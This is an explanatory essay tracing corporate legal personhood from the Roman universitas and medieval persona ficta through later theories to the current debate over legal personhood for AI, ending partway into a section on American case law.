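# The Roman universitas and the debate over legal personhood for AI

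## What a corporate body was in Roman law

A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties in law, such as by owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Human beings are the ordinary case, but companies, universities and states are legal persons too, and lawyers commonly trace the corporate kind back to Rome. Roman law let towns and some associations own property, owe debts and go to court separately from their members. Roman jurists used the word *universitas*, roughly "a whole", for a group that counted for some purposes as one unit in this way. A *collegium* was an association, for example of craftsmen, priests or members of a burial club, and with official permission it too could act as a universitas. Medieval church lawyers described the universitas as a "fictitious person" (*persona ficta*), and modern corporate law grew partly from their work.

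Scholars writing about AI's legal status cite this history because the corporation is the most familiar non-human rights-holder. *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (Pizzetti, 2025) and *Domination and Submission* (Pelloso, 2023) both connect Roman ideas with the legal status of machines. Some scholars treat the Roman town as a precedent for a legal person with no mind of its own, while others reply that every town was made up of people.

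Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, sets out several definitions of a legal person. Under one, a legal person is anything that holds a right or bears a duty. A stricter definition requires both, and one common in continental Europe requires only the capacity to have rights and duties. Kurki prefers to think of legal personhood as a bundle that includes owning property, benefiting from contracts, having standing in court and answering for wrongs. An entity can have some of these without the rest. This view is useful for reading the Roman material because the Roman jurists dealt with such powers one at a time.

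### The rules

Most of what the jurists wrote about the universitas survives in the Digest, a collection of excerpts from their works that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. Sixteen lawyers compiled it, and Watson (2011), in *The Digest of Justinian, Volume 4*, calls it by far the largest of Justinian's three compilations. Scholars cite it by book, title, fragment and section, so D.3.4.7.1 means book 3, title 4, fragment 7, section 1.

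Title 4 of book 3 of the Digest concerns lawsuits for or against a universitas. It stands between a title on agents who litigate for other people and a title on people who look after someone else's affairs. This position helps explain why the jurists in this title discuss who could appear in court and speak for a town, but don't define what a town was.

Scott's English translation, *The Digest or Pandects of Justinian* (1932), is free online. Scholars have often criticised it, and it can mislead on this subject because words like "corporation" make the Latin sound more modern than it is.

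A group needed legal permission to become a universitas; its members' agreement was not enough. The second-century jurist Gaius wrote that statutes, decrees of the Senate and imperial enactments controlled the forming of associations and allowed it "in very few instances" (D.3.4.1). His examples are the partners who collected public taxes, the partners who worked gold, silver and salt mines, the guild of bakers at Rome, and the shipowners, who also had guilds in the provinces.

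In Scott's translation, an association with permission was "like a municipality, entitled to have common property, a common treasure chest" and a representative, whom Gaius called an *actor* or *syndicus* (D.3.4.1.1). Private associations were modeled on the town. Scott writes that whatever the representative does "is considered to be transacted and done by all", but Gaius wrote only that the representative carries out what the members ought to do in common. The suggestion that the law pretends one man's act is everybody's act comes from Scott's translation.

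Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, wrote that a person could represent a town only if a law authorised him or the town council appointed him by a vote with at least two-thirds of the councillors present (D.3.4.3). His contemporary Paul added that the person appointed could count towards the two-thirds. Paul also held that a father and son on the same council each had a vote, even though a Roman father normally had legal power over his son, because each voted as a councillor and not as a member of a household (D.3.4.6). A council could not authorise a man in advance to handle whatever disputes might arise, although Paul acknowledged that by his day many places left such business to regular representatives called syndics.

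Ulpian wrote that the representative appeared in court for the community or association "and not for the members separately" (D.3.4.2).

Modern writers quote Ulpian's rule about debts (D.3.4.7.1) most often. It opens *si quid universitati debetur, singulis non debetur*, meaning that if someone owes something to the universitas, he does not owe it to the individuals. Ulpian adds that the individuals do not owe what the universitas owes. A member of a town therefore cannot collect his share of a debt owed to the town, and a creditor of the town cannot collect from a member.

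Unlike ordinary co-owners, the members of a universitas had no shares in its property. If two men jointly owned a hundred coins and one of them lent the coins out, the jurist Papinian held that the lender could sue for fifty, his own half (D.12.1.13). His claim was for half because the two men already owned the coins in shares.

Marcian, another jurist of the third century, made the same point about property. Theatres, racecourses and the like "belong to the entire community and not to individuals" (D.1.8.6.1). He then drew two consequences, which are better evidence than the general statement because in both the distinction decided real cases. Roman courts took evidence from slaves under torture, but as a rule not against the slave's own master. If every citizen had owned a fraction of the town's slave, this rule would have barred the slave's evidence against any citizen. Two emperors ruled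 that a court could use it, since the slave belonged to the town. Similarly, a freed slave needed a magistrate's permission to take his former master to court. A slave freed by the town needed no permission to summon a citizen, because the citizen had never been his master.

A person and a town that shared property could even be opposing parties in a lawsuit. Pomponius, a second-century jurist, allowed an action to divide an inheritance that a private person and a town held in common (D.3.4.9).

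The last of the main rules concerns changes in membership. For a town council or any other universitas, Ulpian thought it made no difference whether all the members stayed, or only some, or whether "they are all changed" (D.3.4.7.2). If only one member was left, the better view was that he could still sue and be sued. Ulpian gave two reasons, which seem to reflect different ideas of what a universitas was. He said that the right of all has come down to the one who is left, which suggests that the members had held the right together all along. But he also said that the name of the universitas still stands, as if the unit had continued to exist despite the loss of its members. He did not discuss what happens when no members are left.

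### A town borrows money

In an invented example of how these rules work together, a town of 100 citizens borrows 10,000 sesterces. Over the next few years, 20 citizens die and 30 move away. The town does not repay the loan, and the lender goes to court.

The lender must first show that the loan bound the town. Ulpian held that a loan binds a town only if the money was used for the town's benefit; otherwise, only the individuals who arranged the loan are liable (D.12.1.27). If the money went to repairing the town's aqueduct, for example, the town owes the lender 10,000 sesterces.

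The lender therefore sues the town. The praetor, the magistrate whose edict governed civil claims at Rome, allowed actions against towns as well as on their behalf (D.3.4.7). The town still owes the same debt, even though half its citizens have left or died. The lender has no claim against the 50 citizens who remain, the 30 who left or the heirs of the 20 who died. If the 100 had borrowed the money as individuals in equal shares, each would have owed 100 sesterces, and the lender would now have to pursue emigrants and heirs for small sums.

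A representative argues the town's case in court but does not become liable for its debt. If the council has 12 members, at least 8 must be present to appoint him, and he may be one of the 8.

The money comes out of the common chest. If nobody appears for the town, the provincial governor can put the lender in possession of the common property and, after a warning, order its sale (D.3.4.1.2). He will also let an outsider defend the town, as he would for a private person. If the town has no tangible property to seize, the lender can be paid from the debts that other people owe the town (D.3.4.8). If all this raises only 9,000 sesterces, Ulpian's rule gives the lender no way to take the missing 1,000 from the citizens' own houses and fields.

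Most of this is also true of modern companies, but the Romans developed it for towns and did not extend it to their ordinary trading partnerships.

### Where the device stopped

Ulpian doubted whether a victim of fraud could sue a town. He thought the victim could not sue over the town's own fraud, "for how can a municipality commit fraud?" (D.4.3.15.1). But the victim could recover from the town any profit it had received through its administrators' fraud, and could sue the guilty councillors personally.

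Ulpian's question was rhetorical, so he did not explain why a town that could owe money seemed unable to cheat, but the surrounding fragments help. The jurist Labeo had defined fraud as a trick or contrivance for the purpose of deceiving someone, so it required an intention. The action also brought legal disgrace on a defendant who lost, which is presumably why a freed slave could not bring it against his former master. Neither the intention nor the disgrace fits a town very well. The limit on recovery was not specific to towns. In the next sentence Ulpian applied the same rule to a private person who profits from his agent's fraud, although a private person can also commit fraud himself.

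Roman jurists limited this doubt to certain wrongs. In discussing the edict on threats, Ulpian held that the victim had a remedy whether the threat came from a single person, a people, a council, a collegium or some other body (D.4.2.9.1). He reasoned that the edict applied to anything done out of fear and did not specify who had to cause it. In law, therefore, a collegium could intimidate someone, although a town could not commit fraud. Both opinions come from Ulpian's commentary on the praetor's edict, and he evidently saw no need for a theory that covered both.

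Of these texts, a remark by the jurist Florentinus about guarantees (D.46.1.22) comes closest to calling a town a person. A guarantor stands behind another debtor, but when a debtor has died and no heir has yet accepted the inheritance, there seems to be no debtor. Florentinus wrote that the creditor can still take a guarantor for the debt, because the inheritance *personae vice fungitur* (acts in place of a person), just as a town, a *decuria* and a partnership do. (Scott prints "decurion", a single councillor, where Florentinus wrote of a *decuria*, a small corporate unit.) Most partnerships had no corporate standing, so Florentinus probably had in mind the tax-collecting and mining partnerships that Gaius listed.

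Florentinus needed the phrase *personae vice* only to give a guarantor something to guarantee, so it is weak evidence for a whole doctrine. Acting in place of a person is not obviously the same as being one. Gaius wrote that the things in an inheritance belong to nobody until an heir appears (D.1.8.1), so on his account, at least, an inheritance could stand in for a debtor without owning anything.

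### Did the Romans have the concept?

Historians have long argued over what a corporate body was in Roman law. *La nozione di persona giuridica*, an Italian chapter on the history of the legal person, lists specialist books on the Roman material from Mommsen's in 1843 to Orestano's in 1968. Orestano put the phrase "problem of legal persons" in quotation marks in his title.

Pizzetti argues that the Romans did not develop a general category of legal personhood, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties, and that their collective bodies "were not perceived as autonomous centers of legal positions" distinct from the members. He argues that the more robust distinction between a body and its members came from the medieval Church. In a footnote, however, he quotes Ulpian on debts and accepts that the sentence presupposes some autonomy for the universitas. He calls such Roman distinctions "really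 vague".

The texts are too specific to be called vague. They settle whose property a creditor can seize and whether a particular slave can give evidence against a particular citizen. The footnote describes the Digest more accurately than the sentence it qualifies does.

*La nozione di persona giuridica* comes down in a different place on much the same evidence. It agrees that the Romans never worked out an organic theory, but finds in Ulpian's sentence, in an almost empirical form, a conception very close to the modern one. It also quotes the legal historian Francesco Calasso, who in 1954 contrasted a "refined and abstract" Roman conception with the cruder early medieval habit of confusing a group with its members. Calasso's view is the more generous to Rome. (The chapter and Pizzetti's article share a misprint in the Latin, *universitari* for *universitati*, which suggests that at least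 one of them took the famous line from a modern book and not from an edition of the Digest.)

The Roman use of the word *persona* supports the sceptics. In Roman law it usually meant a human being, or the role a human being played, and not a "holder of rights". Pelloso, who teaches Roman law at Verona, traces the modern legal person back to the Roman idea of the mask. Slaves were *personae* too, although a master owned them and even the fund they traded with, the *peculium*, was legally his. Gaius's textbook covers persons, things and actions in turn. Kurki thinks it unlikely that Gaius meant to divide the world into those who hold rights and those who do not, as later readers assumed, since he discussed slaves under both persons and things. Modern scholars introduced that strict division, beginning with Renaissance humanists such as Hugues Doneau in the sixteenth century. Asking whether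 a Roman jurist would have classed a town as a person in this sense therefore assumes a distinction he did not make.

The jurists' grammar supports the same conclusion. In Scott's translation, Ulpian asks how "a municipality" could commit fraud, but the Latin uses the plural *municipes* and asks what the townspeople could do by fraud. Some Romanists therefore read Gaius's associations as concrete unions of people, organised like a city, rather than as abstract entities separate from their members. This reading explains the plural well, but it is harder to reconcile with the case of the town's slave, which depended on the townspeople not owning him, even collectively in shares.

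The sceptics are right that Roman jurists had no general concept of a legal person, but the rules in the Digest are evidence against the rest of their case. The jurists felt no need for the concept, yet they separated a town's property, debts and lawsuits from those of its citizens with some precision. In Kurki's terms, a Roman town held much of the bundle that makes up legal personhood. It could own, owe, sue and be sued, always through human representatives, but it could not commit fraud.

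One kind of modern legal person, the foundation, lacks even this much Roman support. A foundation consists of property dedicated to a purpose and has no members. *La nozione di persona giuridica* finds no equivalent in Roman law, except possibly the inheritance waiting for an heir, an arrangement that ended as soon as the heir accepted.

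## How medieval lawyers came to call it a fictitious person

By the twelfth century, monasteries, towns and cathedral chapters (the groups of priests who ran cathedrals) had owned land and fought lawsuits for generations. Members died and others took their places, but the property stayed with the institution. A thirteenth-century English treatise attributed to Henry of Bracton, quoted at length in *Perpetual by nature* (Anello, 2022), compares such a body to a flock of sheep, which is still the same flock after every sheep in it has been replaced. Bracton concluded that an abbot claiming land in court did not have to trace his right from abbot to abbot, as an heir had to trace his from ancestor to ancestor, because the right had belonged to the church all along.

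The canonists, scholars of Church law, also refined Ulpian's rule about the last surviving member. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia on New Advent, the survivor in canon law keeps the group's rights for the college and not for himself. He can choose a new head for the college, but he can't choose himself.

Lawyers could do all of this without a theory of persons, but they had difficulty with acts that seemed to need a human being, such as swearing an oath or committing a sin.

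### Oaths and ownership

Medieval courts sometimes wanted litigants to swear oaths in person. A rule of 1245, given in English in IntraText's *I Council of Lyon*, normally barred judges delegated by the pope from making the parties appear in person. One exception was for an oath "regarding calumny", in which a party swore that he was not litigating in bad faith. A chapter of forty canons could hardly appear in person, and it was unclear whether one canon's oath would suffice for the other thirty-nine.

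Sinibaldo de' Fieschi, who taught canon law before he became Pope Innocent IV in 1243, wrote a commentary on the Decretals, the official collection of papal rulings. In it he held that one representative could swear an oath for a college, "since the college is in corporate matters figured as a person", in the translation that Anello uses. The Latin verb is *fingatur*, and the later phrase *persona ficta* condenses this clause. Innocent's statement is narrower than the phrase, because he wrote that the law imagines the college as one person for the business of the group, to explain why a single oath was enough.

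Innocent did not use the device everywhere he could have. He said that a church's property belonged to Christ, or else to the church, meaning the gathering of the faithful (*aggregatio fidelium*), and not to the prelate. If he had thought of the imagined person as the general owner of corporate property, he would probably have said so here. His clause about oaths, like Florentinus's remark about guarantees in the Digest, solved one problem, and later writers built much more on it than he did.

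### Who could be punished

Excommunication cut a Christian off from the sacraments and from ordinary dealings with other Christians. Canonists had an old warning against imposing it on groups. *La tradición canónica sobre la responsabilidad penal de universitates y collegia* (Viejo-Ximénez, 2022) describes a letter in which Augustine rebuked a young bishop who had excommunicated a count and his whole household. Augustine knew of no ground for condemning a son for his father's sin or a slave for his master's. A baby born in the house while the sentence lasted could not be baptized, even in danger of death. Gratian's *Decretum*, the standard twelfth-century textbook of canon law, included the letter.

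Around 1215 Johannes Teutonicus, the main commentator on Gratian, applied the warning to corporate bodies. If a bishop excommunicated a church and all its canons then died and were replaced, it would still be the same church, so the new canons would be under the sentence too, unless the old ones had asked for absolution. Johannes thought this absurd. He also argued that nobody could accuse a universitas of a crime, because it had to defend itself through a representative and criminal courts did not admit representatives.

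Innocent also concluded that a universitas cannot be excommunicated. He wrote that it cannot do wrong, because words like "chapter", "people" and "tribe" are *nomina iuris*, names of law and not of persons. His second reason, which is close to Johannes's, was that the universitas remains the same after the offence, and it would be very unfair to excommunicate later members who had done nothing.

The best-known reason for not excommunicating a universitas is that it has no soul. That reason isn't in this passage. Viejo-Ximénez quotes it from William Durand (d. 1296), who wrote a manual of court procedure. Durand argued that a universitas can't be excommunicated because excommunication binds the soul. He was explaining a ban that Innocent had already issued, and he acknowledged that the ban itself gave a different reason.

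In that ban, Innocent forbade judges to excommunicate a universitas or college and told them to use the penalty only against guilty members. The ban belongs to the legislation that followed Innocent's 1245 Council of Lyon, not to the council itself. Viejo-Ximénez dates it to 21 April 1246. According to IntraText, Innocent published a second collection of twelve decrees that day, eight months after the 22 constitutions associated with the council. The 1245 rules on excommunication concern matters such as the judge's duty to put the sentence and his reasons in writing.

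In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), the American philosopher John Dewey suspected a political motive. He pointed out that Innocent strongly supported papal supremacy, and argued that a chapter regarded as an entity would hardly suffer from excommunication, whereas excommunicating every member would hurt. The decree of 1246 is difficult to reconcile with this, because Innocent let judges excommunicate only the guilty members.

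Commenting on another ruling, he repeated that nobody can accuse or punish a universitas, only the wrongdoers, but he allowed civil suits against it and money penalties for the wrongs of those who governed it. If the dean of a cathedral chapter, backed by most of the canons, seizes a neighbour's mill, the neighbour can sue the chapter, which may have to pay. The bishop can excommunicate the dean and the canons who took part, but not the chapter, because that sentence would also fall on the canons who objected and on those who join later.

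Other lawyers were willing to say that the chapter itself had done wrong. Accursius, who compiled the standard commentary on the Digest in the same period, thought a universitas could commit both fraud and intimidation. Ulpian had asked how a town could commit fraud, implying that it could not, so Accursius added a word to make the question how a town could *easily* commit fraud. The same qualification entered the standard commentary on Gratian.

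Church practice was also harsher than Innocent's "impossible" suggests. The Fourth Lateran Council of 1215 had used the interdict, a ban on church services, against the lands of princes who broke the peace among Christians. Canon law kept penalties for whole communities until 1983. Żurowski (1965), in *Ewolucja pojęcia kary właściwej dla zbiorowości*, complained that historians had generalised about collective guilt from a handful of quotations, including Innocent's, and that some had copied these from earlier historians. The complaint is fair, because Innocent's sentence is good evidence of his view of excommunication but poor evidence that medieval lawyers in general thought a corporate body incapable of wrong.

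In the fourteenth century Bartolus of Sassoferrato, the most influential jurist of Roman law of his time, started from the fiction but reached a conclusion closer to that of Accursius. He conceded to the philosophers that a university is really nothing more than its scholars. In law, however, it counts as one person distinct from them, since it remains the same university after they have all left and others have come. Some acts, such as passing a town statute, can only be performed by a corporate body, and if the statute was unlawful, the town itself had done wrong. A town could also be at fault for neglecting a duty. But it could not commit murder in the proper sense, because killing someone takes a real person. So although Bartolus held that a corporate body was a person only by fiction, he thought its liability depended on the kind of act.

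### What "fiction" meant

To a medieval lawyer, a legal fiction was a rule for treating something as true for a stated purpose, even though everyone in court knew it was not. "Fictitious person" was therefore not the accusation it can sound like in ordinary English. The Latin verb *fingere* can mean to shape or make as well as to pretend, and Dewey notes that the English jurist Frederick Pollock preferred the sense of making.

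Retallick (2019), in *Nominalism and Conciliarism*, reports that research over the past few decades has concluded that the lawyers developed the fiction separately from nominalism, the philosophical view that only individual things exist and that general terms are just names, although nominalism may have reinforced it. Historians who followed the German jurist Otto von Gierke used to connect the two, and Innocent's remark about "names of law" does suggest a link. On the newer account, the lawyers were saying that a corporation's personality rests on law alone, and took no position on the metaphysics of groups.

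William of Ockham, the most famous philosopher linked with nominalism, objected on metaphysical grounds. He argued that a fictitious entity cannot perform real acts or hold real rights, so a corporation is just a collection of real individuals. This objection would be serious if the lawyers had claimed that the universitas acts by itself. Innocent did not need to claim this, because one human being swore the oath and the law counted it as the college's.

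The fiction also did not settle who could create a corporation. A lawyer could consistently hold that a guild is a person only in law and that its founders need no one's permission to set it up. Medieval jurists did think that an association needed recognition from an authority, but Viejo-Ximénez traces this to their reading of Gaius in the Digest. Canon law also recognises corporate bodies that no ruler made. Innocent regarded the Church as God's foundation. Anello notes that the Church's present code still distinguishes "moral persons", such as the Catholic Church, which exist without any outside authority, from "juridical persons", which the law creates.

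According to Dewey, the idea that corporate power must come from the state has a separate and mostly later history. Rising national states saw guilds, communes and religious orders as rivals, and the quickest way to subdue them was to treat them as conspiracies unless the state had licensed them. Canonists also had some part in this. Dewey quotes the American lawyer Ernst Freund, who thought canonist influence lay behind the English doctrine, established by the fifteenth century, that no group could act as a corporation without positive authorisation.

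### Four later theories

The two ideas merged in the nineteenth century. Pizzetti notes that in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as an artificial, invisible and intangible creation of the law. New Hampshire had tried to rewrite the college's royal charter and bring the college under public control. The college won even though it was a creation of the law, because the Supreme Court held that its charter was a contract, which the state could not break.

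In Germany, Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave the fiction its strictest form in 1840. In his account, a corporation could own property but could not know, intend or do anything, and the people who ran it were like the guardians of a small child. Only an act of the state could create it. The Church's code of 1917 also gave corporate bodies the same standing as minors, since both act through representatives. Gierke answered Savigny that a German association was a living body with its own will that existed before the law recognized it. The dispute had practical consequences because Germany was drafting a civil code, and the two camps disagreed about how much it should draw on Roman law.

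Later writers usually sort the possible views into four:

- On the fiction theory, a corporation is a person only because the law treats it as one. The only real persons are human beings.
- On the concession theory, a corporation has whatever legal powers the state has granted it and no others. Someone who holds this view need not care whether groups are real.
- On the aggregate theory, "corporation" is a collective name for the members, and its rights and duties are ultimately theirs.
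- On the real-entity theory, an organised group has a life and will of its own, and the law recognises it as a person without having made it one.

*Dartmouth College* and Savigny both show how easily the idea that a corporation is a person in law combines with the idea that the state grants it its powers. But a canonist can accept that the Church is a person in law and deny that any state granted it its powers.

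The survey *The Historical Development of the Common-Law Conception of a Corporation* (1903) described a range of theories of the corporation. At one end was Gierke's "real, living being", and at the other was the French jurist Léon Duguit's view that a corporation was only "the shadow of a name". The survey avoided choosing between them by defining a corporation as an association that the law treats in many respects as if it were a person.

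### Dewey's way out

Dewey thought courts could also avoid the choice, and mostly had. Judges and legislators had never agreed on what makes something a legal person, but courts had decided cases anyway, sometimes with no theory at all. English law had used the trust, under which one person holds property for the benefit of others, to do much of what continental lawyers did with corporate personality.

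His main evidence is that each theory had served opposite ends. Some people called trade unions real persons to make them pay damages, and others did so to raise their standing against outside control. Treating a union as a mere collection of workers could weaken it in collective bargaining but also put its funds beyond a creditor's reach. Opposite theories could also serve the same end. Duguit denied that the state was a person and the English political theorist Ernest Barker insisted that it was, yet both wanted it to answer in court for what its officials did.

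The medieval material supports him better than his own remarks on Innocent do. Retallick describes how the canonist Hostiensis treated the pope and cardinals as a single corporation, and how later writers extended the idea to argue that a general council of the Church could depose a pope. Juan de Torquemada, defending the papacy in the fifteenth century, turned corporation theory against them by arguing that a council is a legal fiction and so has no mind or will of its own. In the case of the stolen mill, Innocent and Accursius would disagree about whether the chapter had done wrong, but both could make it pay.

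Dewey blamed the confusion on an assumption that something must have certain inner properties, such as a will, before the law can call it a person. He compared this to arguing that a wine cannot be "dry" because it is a liquid. He proposed that "person" in law should mean whatever has rights and duties, and that lawyers should define it by the consequences of having them.

He did not claim that theories were harmless. He thought American companies had benefited from being treated both as entities, which gave them secure title to property, and as fictions, which gave them an excuse from some duties that bound ordinary people. But he denied that a judge could settle a case just by settling the theory.

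Dewey also saw the objection that if no inner nature is required, molecules and trees could be legal persons too. He replied that rights and duties would not change what a molecule or a tree does. Human beings and organised groups act differently depending on which rights and duties they have, and he considered it a question of fact which other things, if any, do the same.

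## The argument from corporate history to legal personhood for AI

Dewey left it open which things, apart from human beings and organised groups, would act differently if the law gave them rights and duties. AI systems are now an obvious candidate, and lawyers who consider them often start from the corporation. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The law has made legal persons of entities that have no minds, such as towns and companies.
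2. It did so because this was useful.
3. An AI system's lack of a mind therefore does not prevent the law from making it a legal person.
4. The law should therefore make AI systems legal persons wherever that would be useful.

A Roman town with a common chest could own property and owe money without having a mind, as any modern company can, so the lack of a mind does not rule out legal personhood. Some legal persons have no members either. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) describes the 2017 New Zealand statute that made the Whanganui River a legal person, with appointed guardians to act for it. Pizzetti cites a 1925 judgment that called a Hindu idol a "juristic entity". Even legislators who oppose personhood for AI seem to accept that the law could grant it. In 2024 Utah passed a statute forbidding government bodies to grant it, which would have been unnecessary if granting it were impossible.

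The conclusion that AI systems *should* be legal persons where this is useful needs different evidence. Companies turned out to be useful legal persons, but this is little evidence that delivery robots or trading software would be. Someone who wants to make a delivery robot a legal person has to show that the new status would achieve something that insurance or a rule making the owner pay would not achieve more easily. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, mention a similar objection about animals and the environment, that legal personality may be neither the only tool nor the best one.

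The reasons for giving companies legal personhood may not apply to AI either. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor point out in *AI as Legal Persons* that corporate personhood encourages investment and enterprise. They find this reason weaker for AI systems because it is harder to identify a common purpose among the people involved with one.

Legal personhood for AI could also have drawbacks. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a form of limited liability. If an AI entity causes harm, the victim can claim the entity's assets but not its owner's. This resembles Ulpian's rule that individuals do not owe what the universitas owes. But an AI entity would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business among many entities with very little money in each.

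Suppose a company with €1 million in assets runs 500 delivery robots, and one of them causes a pedestrian €80,000 in losses. If the robots are the company's property and the company is liable, the pedestrian can recover the full amount. If each robot is a separate legal person with €2,000 of its own, the pedestrian can recover only €2,000. Zucca adds that many such entities would run on the same underlying model, so a single defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Under current liability rules, the model's developer would bear only a small part of the cost. The history of towns and monasteries does not help in estimating the size of these losses.

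### Who uses the argument

Baeyaert, an independent researcher in AI ethics and governance, uses this history to argue for limited recognition of AI systems in particular contexts, with human beings ultimately liable. In Baeyaert's account, legal personhood has served practical purposes of government and has never been a reward for moral worth, so an entity does not need consciousness to qualify. Baeyaert limits the proposal because companies went on to claim constitutional rights and sometimes used their status to deflect responsibility from the people in charge.

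Baeyaert also separates legal status from liability. A court can hold a developer strictly liable for harm without calling the AI system a person. The distinction is correct, but it weakens the case for legal personhood, since filling gaps in liability is one of the main benefits supporters promise.

Pizzetti comes close to stating the first three steps of the argument. He says that companies are legal persons although they have no natural reason or will, and that infants are legal persons although they cannot yet exercise either. He thinks this makes it difficult to deny all legal standing to robots that make decisions. But he does not want robots to be legal persons. Human personhood involves dignity, which he thinks a machine can never have, and he considers corporate personhood a poor fit because human beings make up and govern corporations. He suggests a new status between person and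 thing, "legal agentivity". A robot with this status could have limited rights and responsibilities of its own, but no dignity.

His best precedent for a legal status between person and thing is recent biomedical law, which he argues has given embryos and donated corpses some protection without making them full persons. However, he does not specify which rights and responsibilities agentivity would include, and he calls the scenario purely speculative. He also asks who would fund a robot's obligations and how anyone could punish it, but agentivity does not resolve either question.

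The idea received its most prominent political hearing in the European Parliament, which asked the Commission in a resolution of 16 February 2017 to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Novelli and colleagues explain that the proposal was aimed particularly at cases where nobody could reasonably hold a robot's creators or operators responsible. The resolution's paragraph on electronic persons relies entirely on the proposal's usefulness and does not mention Rome or the corporation.

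Critics mostly attacked the supposed benefit. Within four months the EU's Economic and Social Committee objected that a legal status for robots carried an unacceptable risk of moral hazard, since people would take less care if a robot bore the consequences. An open letter from 156 AI experts in 14 countries also opposed the proposal. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that people or existing kinds of legal person could generally answer for the harm done by even fully autonomous technology. Where they could not, it preferred new laws directed at individuals over creating a new category of legal person.

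In October 2020 the Parliament reversed itself and said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU might not have been able to create electronic persons anyway because, as Novelli and colleagues noted in 2021, its member states decide who counts as a person in national law.

Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017, but this had no concrete effect on the enforcement of rights. Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister in 2025, although the prime minister keeps full legal responsibility for Diella's work.

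As of late 2026, EU law treats AI systems as products, and four US states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws against AI personhood or related bans, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. In September, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator is introducing a similar bill. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) write in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run by itself.

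*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) criticises the state bans as premature because they close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. The bans are not permanent, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes, but they do put the burden on anyone who later finds a use for AI personhood.

### How precedent steers the debate

Novelli, Floridi and Sartor describe the debate over legal personhood for AI as path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices affect which later ones people take seriously. Corporate history is one of the influences they identify. Writers take the criteria that once justified legal personhood for companies and ask whether AI systems meet them. As early as the 1980s, Willick suggested that computers might gain legal recognition as corporations had, and compared computers with women and Black Americans,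 whom the law had once excluded.

Technology and politics have also affected the debate. Scholars have tended to discuss broad packages of rights in periods of optimism about AI and single, narrow rights in more sceptical periods. The 2017 resolution renewed interest in the subject, and the citation count of Lawrence Solum's 1992 article on AI personhood roughly doubled after that year.

Novelli and colleagues begin with a story that the jurist Gustav Schwarz published in 1908, in which a group of ancient philosophers wake up in the modern world and see a streetcar. They know that carts need horses, so one of them concludes that a fictitious horse must be pulling it. Another finally suggests that it is a new kind of cart with a different source of power, and that they should not confuse it with the old kind. Schwarz's story is a joke about theories of legal personhood, but it also applies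 to people who can think about AI only as an unusual kind of company.

Companies acted as units in commerce before the law had fully worked out their status. Novelli and colleagues think AI systems would similarly have to perform social roles for a long time before a court recognised one without a statute. They admit the evidence is too thin for a reliable prediction.

### Was the fictitious person Roman?

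Baeyaert writes that *persona ficta* emerged "in classical Roman jurisprudence" and allowed towns, guilds and religious orders to act as single legal subjects. But the phrase comes from medieval canonists, who worked about a thousand years after Ulpian. The nearest Roman equivalent is Florentinus's remark that a town, like an inheritance that an heir has not yet accepted, acts in place of a person.

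Opponents of AI personhood also make mistakes about this history. Hoel and Aguirre correctly connect the fictitious person with Innocent IV, but they write that in his commentary he distinguished institutions from human beings on the ground that institutions have no soul. That argument is William Durand's, and Innocent does not use it in his passage on excommunication.

Most of the argument for AI personhood is unaffected by the correction. Baeyaert is right that Roman towns could own property, owe debts and go to court as units, and this makes them counterexamples whatever the Romans called them. A modern company would be just as good a counterexample, even if Rome had never had any corporate bodies.

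The claim about usefulness is less secure. Baeyaert describes the Roman fiction as a response to administrative needs, such as managing public infrastructure and temple property. This makes the fiction sound like a general policy, but the Digest mostly contains answers to particular questions. The jurists' answers were no doubt convenient, but they did not usually give convenience as the reason. Ulpian, for example, gave two reasons for letting a last surviving member sue, and neither was convenience. Roman law also restricted associations, as Baeyaert acknowledges.

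The correction also changes how the precedent applies to AI. The Roman jurists considered legal powers one at a time, and Innocent introduced his fiction to solve a problem about oaths. Someone who follows these examples would ask separately whether an AI system should hold a fund, make a contract or appear in court, and would want evidence of benefit for each, rather than ask whether it should have a single status called fictitious personhood. These examples support Baeyaert's proposal for limited recognition better than the history in Baeyaert's own article does.

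### An invented tradition?

Selkälä and Rajavuori made a more general objection in *Traditions, Myths, and Utopias of Personhood* (2017). They borrowed the historian Eric Hobsbawm's idea of an "invented tradition", a new tradition that people construct from ancient materials. Their main example is the distinction between persons and things, which lawyers like to trace to Gaius.

Selkälä and Rajavuori accept that the distinction began in Roman law but, like Kurki, think it gained its present meaning much later. In their account, Kant made the capacity for moral action a condition of personhood, and Savigny concluded that only human beings naturally have legal capacity. Selkälä and Rajavuori also apply the objection to their own essay, because they think anyone who writes about legal personhood has to construct a tradition.

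Novelli, Floridi and Sartor describe a sequence in which slavery gradually disappeared in the late Roman empire, all human beings came to count as persons, and the law then extended personhood to companies and associations. This sequence makes personhood for AI look like the natural next step, but the law did not develop in that order. Gaius was already describing associations with a common chest in the second century, and the Digest still contained detailed rules about slaves in 533.

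The best reply is that the argument works even if its examples have no historical connection. A Roman town and a New Zealand river can both show that legal persons need not have minds. Corporations do have a real connection to Roman law, because medieval lawyers such as Accursius worked directly from the Digest, though they changed the meaning of its texts, sometimes a great deal.

This reply does not help people who argue that the law has kept extending personhood and that AI comes next, because their argument requires a continuous tradition that moves in one direction. Selkälä and Rajavuori give reasons to doubt that such a tradition exists. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while companies were gaining rights, municipalities in Sweden and Finland auctioned poor children in their care to the lowest bidder, and some of the children lived in conditions close to slavery.

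### What American courts have looked for

Novelli and colleagues base their forecast about courts partly on a 2021 study by the legal scholar Banteka. Banteka examined American cases from 1809 onwards to find what courts had relied on when deciding whether an artificial entity was a legal person.

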